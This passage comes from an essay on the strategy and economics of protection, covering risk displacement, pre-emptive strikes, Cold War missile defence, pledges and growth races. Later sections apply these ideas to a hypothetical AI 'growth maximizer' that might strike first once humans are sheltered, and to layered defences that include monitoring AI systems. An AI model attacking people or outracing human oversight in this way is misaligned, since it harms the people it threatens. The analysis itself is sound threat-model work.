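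Separate owners tend to spend too much on protection when it shifts danger onto others. In Bier's example, a very expensive technology makes buildings of more than 100 storeys invulnerable. If terrorists then attack buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest towers are safer but the country hardly is. Bier's attackers always have another building to attack, so each owner's protection harms the rest. In the ransomware model of Laszka and colleagues, owners spend too little, because each company's backups help the others by discouraging attackers.

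### Threats made before protection is finished

Protection takes time to put in place, so a visible programme can prompt an extortionist to act before it is finished. Suppose an attack on an unprotected collection would succeed 40 percent of the time today, and the extortionist expects better weapons to raise this to 80 percent in five years. With a loss of 1,000 and an even chance that the extortionist follows through, the owner's exposure is 200 now and 400 in five years, so the extortionist does better to wait. If the owner announces a backup programme that will cut exposure to 40 in three years, the extortionist does better to make the demand now. The owner still gains, because the demand can extract only 200 instead of 400, but it comes years earlier, before the copies are made.

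A state that wants to destroy a site has a reason to attack early if its enemy is about to make that harder. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started running, partly because bombing it later would have spread radioactive material. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran's nuclear programme would soon enter a "zone of immunity", mainly because Iran was moving uranium enrichment to Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. He meant this as a reason to consider attacking early. Israel held back, and when the United States bombed Fordow in June 2025 it used twelve of its largest bunker-busting bombs, which Israel did not have. Burying the plant increased the pressure for an early strike and made the eventual strike much harder.

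These cases are a reason to do the quick work first, and to do it quietly. A museum can photograph its collection in months, whereas a new vault may take years. Owners who begin before anyone threatens them, as ICARDA did with its seeds, may avoid the problem altogether. Attackers also won't rush to strike before a programme is finished if they don't know about it, though a government will struggle to hide spending that its parliament has to approve.

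### What attackers learn from protection

Protection can also show an attacker what the owner values. Armies can respect a site under the Hague Convention only if they know where it is, so the list of protected sites has to be public, and extortionists looking for a site to threaten can read it too. The list helps deter commanders who fear prosecution but exposes sites to extortionists who do not, so a government facing both has to decide which is the greater danger. The choice is easier for movable objects such as paintings, because they need no protective emblem if they are hidden.

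Extra protection can also reveal an owner's weak points to an attacker. Suppose an attack on a warehouse would succeed half the time and there is a 10 percent chance that anyone will try. New guards lower the chance of success to 40 percent, but a thief who sees them suspects a weak wall, and the chance of an attack rises to 20 percent. The risk of a successful attack therefore rises from 5 to 8 percent. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, finds that when weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, the defender should generally spend as if it didn't know which were weak. When weak sites are easier to improve, fixing them may be worth revealing where they are.

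Bier nevertheless finds that a defender with a sensible plan usually does better to publish it, since attackers then avoid the most valuable sites or give up. She gives several exceptions. A country with too few air marshals to cover every flight should hide which flights they are on. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems because breaking into them is more impressive. And an attacker who does not know what is valuable may work it out from what is guarded. Computer security teams exploit this kind of ignorance with "honey pots", machines that only appear to hold valuable data. A museum could similarly give ordinary pictures the same locks and cases as its masterpieces, so that thieves could not tell from the protection which were valuable, though it would have to pay for the extra locks and cases.

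### Mutual hostages and missile defence

During the Cold War many strategists thought that protecting people could make a nuclear war more likely. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling compared the nuclear standoff to the ancient practice of rulers exchanging hostages to guarantee an agreement, since the Soviet Union and the United States in effect held each other's cities hostage. He thought that weapons able to destroy the other side's missiles gave their owner a reason to strike first, while weapons able to kill only people did not. He therefore argued that measures against surprise attack should give protecting missiles priority over protecting people.

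A missile defence can look aggressive to a rival because it may help mainly if its owner strikes first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. If its rival strikes first with everything, 900 warheads get through. But if the country with the defence strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads on the ground, it can stop the remaining 100. The rival therefore has reason to build more warheads, and in a crisis it may feel pressure to fire before it loses them.

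The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this reasoning in 1967, saying that missile defences save lives and kill nobody. Donald Brennan, an American strategist who popularised the acronym MAD for mutual assured destruction, agreed that a government should try to keep its own people alive instead of relying on its power to kill the enemy's. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued that the Soviet Union would build enough missiles to overwhelm a large American shield. His view largely prevailed. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and two years later they reduced this to one site.

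In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. When Vladimir Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons in 2018, including a manoeuvring glider designed to evade defences, he described them as an answer to that decision. This is fairly good evidence that rivals respond to missile defence by building weapons, though Russia might have wanted the glider anyway. It is much harder to say whether defences make an attack more likely, because nobody launched a nuclear attack while the treaty was in force and nobody has since.

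Shelters alarm rivals only when the country building them also has the weapons for a nuclear first strike. The Finnish and Swiss programmes did not lead Moscow to expect an attack, since neither country could carry out such a strike. The American plan to evacuate cities worried Moscow more because the United States had thousands of warheads.

The economist Oliver Williamson made a related argument about business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a supplier spends 100 on machinery to make a part that only one buyer wants, and could sell the machinery for 30 if the buyer walked away. The supplier could lose 70, so it may refuse the deal. The buyer can remove that risk by handing over something worth 70 that it forfeits if it cancels. Williamson thought the best pledge is something the giver treasures and the holder does not, so a king who must send one of two equally loved daughters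 as a hostage should send the ugly one, because her captor would be less tempted to keep her.

A pledge resembles a hostage taken by force, because both rely on the owner's attachment to what is held. A pledge also stops working if the owner can replace it, so a buyer who secretly holds a perfect duplicate has little to lose by breaking the promise. Owners who protect everything they care about may find it harder to make believable promises, and partners may ask them for larger pledges.

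This objection to protection is serious when both sides are exposed and each holds back for fear of the other. It is much weaker against a growth maximizer, which has nothing comparable at risk. The exposure of human cities then restrains only the humans, so protecting the cities doesn't remove any restraint on the maximizer. Carlsmith makes a similar point about "locust-like" rivals. He thinks people cannot agree with them to avoid a wasteful race, because such rivals want the race.

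The exposure of human cities may have reassured a growth maximizer that people would not dare to attack its power stations and chip factories. Once people are safe in shelters, it may expect an attack and strike first. People could reduce this danger by protecting themselves without building up weapons, as Finland and Switzerland did, or by leaving things they can replace exposed as a pledge. Hendrycks and colleagues propose something like this pledge when they ask rival powers to leave their data centres open to sabotage. Data centres can be rebuilt, so this puts less at risk than an arrangement that relies on exposed cities.

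### The cost of protection in a growth race

Resources spent on protection cannot go toward growth, while a rival with nothing to protect can invest everything. The long-run effect depends on whether the owner spends on protection once or keeps spending in proportion to its wealth.

Suppose two groups start with equal resources and both could grow by 20 percent a year. If one spends 5 percent of its resources on protection at the start and nothing afterwards, it stays 5 percent behind for ever, which is a delay of between three and four months. If it instead accepts a standing cost that reduces its growth to 19 percent a year, its resources relative to the rival's after t years are

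(1.19 / 1.20)ᵗ

| Years | After a one-time outlay of 5 percent | With growth of 19 instead of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 92% |
| 50 | 95% | 66% |
| 100 | 95% | 43% |

The standing cost looks smaller for the first six years but leaves the protector a third behind after fifty. Christiano draws the same distinction in his essay on the strategy-stealing assumption. A one-time disadvantage reduces people's influence by a fixed share, so the assumption still holds approximately, while a compounding disadvantage eventually removes nearly all of their influence. This can take a long time. If people began with 99 percent of all resources and grew at 19 percent a year against an opponent growing at 20 percent, they would still have 98.5 percent after fifty years, and the opponent would need about 550 years to catch up.

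Many protective measures have a yearly cost that does not grow with the economy. The number of Vermeers is fixed, and an old forest does not need more rangers when its owner gets richer. If an owner starts with 100, grows at 20 percent a year and pays 1 a year forever, the payments reduce its long-run resources by exactly as much as a single payment of 5 at the start. A fixed yearly cost therefore has the same kind of long-run effect as the one-time outlay in the table.

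The cost of protection keeps rising if the danger grows with the attacker's resources. A city that needs twice as many interceptors whenever its rival builds twice as many drones has to keep spending a constant share of its wealth. The American dispersal programme faced this problem when Soviet warheads multiplied faster than anyone could build new towns. In a long race, the best protections are those an attacker cannot overcome by spending more, such as distant copies of a text or a seed collection, and those whose everyday benefits cover their cost, such as secure software, which also prevents ordinary crime, and cleaner air, which also prevents ordinary infections.

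The rival that most worries Carlsmith would burn through a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Such a small edge can decide a race for unclaimed territory. Suppose two fleets set out together from bases ten light-years apart, and one travels 1 percent faster. If we ignore the expansion of space, the slower fleet arrives first only within a ball about 500 light-years in radius. Guarding the people on Earth need not slow a fleet once its owner has enough resources to do both. A fleet that had to wait until everyone at home was safe would lose much more territory.

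Proposals to defend people with obedient AI usually combine several layers, such as secure software, disease detection, physical defences and the monitoring of other AI systems. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of attacks, fewer than 1 in 100 get through. But a rival will look for the field with the fewest layers. If a country has three layers against disease and only one against hacking, each hacking attempt has a one-in-five chance of success. Attackers can therefore switch methods as well as targets, and one unprotected route may be enough for them to win outright. Adding layers also costs more, and four that each took a quarter of a percentage point off growth would together produce the 19 percent in the table.

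AI labour will make guards and sensors cheaper, but it will also make the rival's weapons cheaper, so defence may still take as large a share of resources. A lawful defender also needs permission to inspect a factory or shut down a server, while an attacker can break in. Defenders can make up for some of this if they begin with far more resources and pay for slow, one-time projects while they are still well ahead.

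### Who is protected first

No government can protect everything at once. To reduce its exposure most, it would first protect the people and things for which those in power would concede the most, though this is unfair. A president's children would come before anyone else's, and a capital before a province. Between 1958 and 1961 the American government built a secret bunker for Congress, with room for more than 1,000 people, under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, but it never built enough shelters for the public.

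Leaders whose families are safe are harder to blackmail personally, which helps everybody they govern. But they also find it easier to refuse a demand when other people will suffer for the refusal. A government that shelters itself first reduces the harm its leaders would face for refusing, without reducing the harm to the public.

The United States spread some of its security spending too widely after September 2001. *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) reports that Congress divided more than a third of the money for emergency preparedness equally among the states. Wyoming, with about half a million people, received nearly 40 times as much of this equally divided money per resident as New York. Local officials received equipment that they did not expect to use. By 2006 the government's list of important assets had about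 77,000 entries, including a petting zoo, and Indiana had more entries than New York.

Bier criticises the equal shares because an attacker is far more likely to choose New York. Officials from small states replied by asserting "the right of their citizens to get the same kind of protection". Their argument is weak if the aim is to prevent the most damage, since the money would save more lives elsewhere. It is stronger as a claim about what a government owes each citizen, and planners who reject it should admit that they are asking some people to accept more risk for others' sake. Bier also suggests that in a country where attackers mostly want to hit synagogues, the best policy may be to guard synagogues and leave mosques unguarded, even if the government cares more about the mosques. Many citizens would find that hard to accept, though the reasoning is based on where the danger is, not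 on whose worship matters more.

Private protection also moves danger from those who can pay to those who cannot, because attackers switch to unprotected targets. Suppose a kidnapper will choose one of 1,000 families at random, avoiding any that have guards. If 100 families hire guards, the risk to each of the others rises by about a ninth. If 900 do, the risk to each of the other 100 is ten times what it was. In both cases, the number of kidnappings stays the same. Public protection could avoid this by covering the poorest families first, or by paying for policing that makes every kidnapping less likely to succeed.

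If AI makes strong protection possible, the AI's owners will probably get it first. Whether an extortionist then threatens everyone else depends on whether the owners care about them. Owners who do care can be extorted through threats to any unprotected stranger, so they have a selfish reason to protect strangers too. People whom nobody powerful would make concessions to save are poor hostages, but they also have nobody to pay for their shelter, and a rival who wants their land or water can simply take it.
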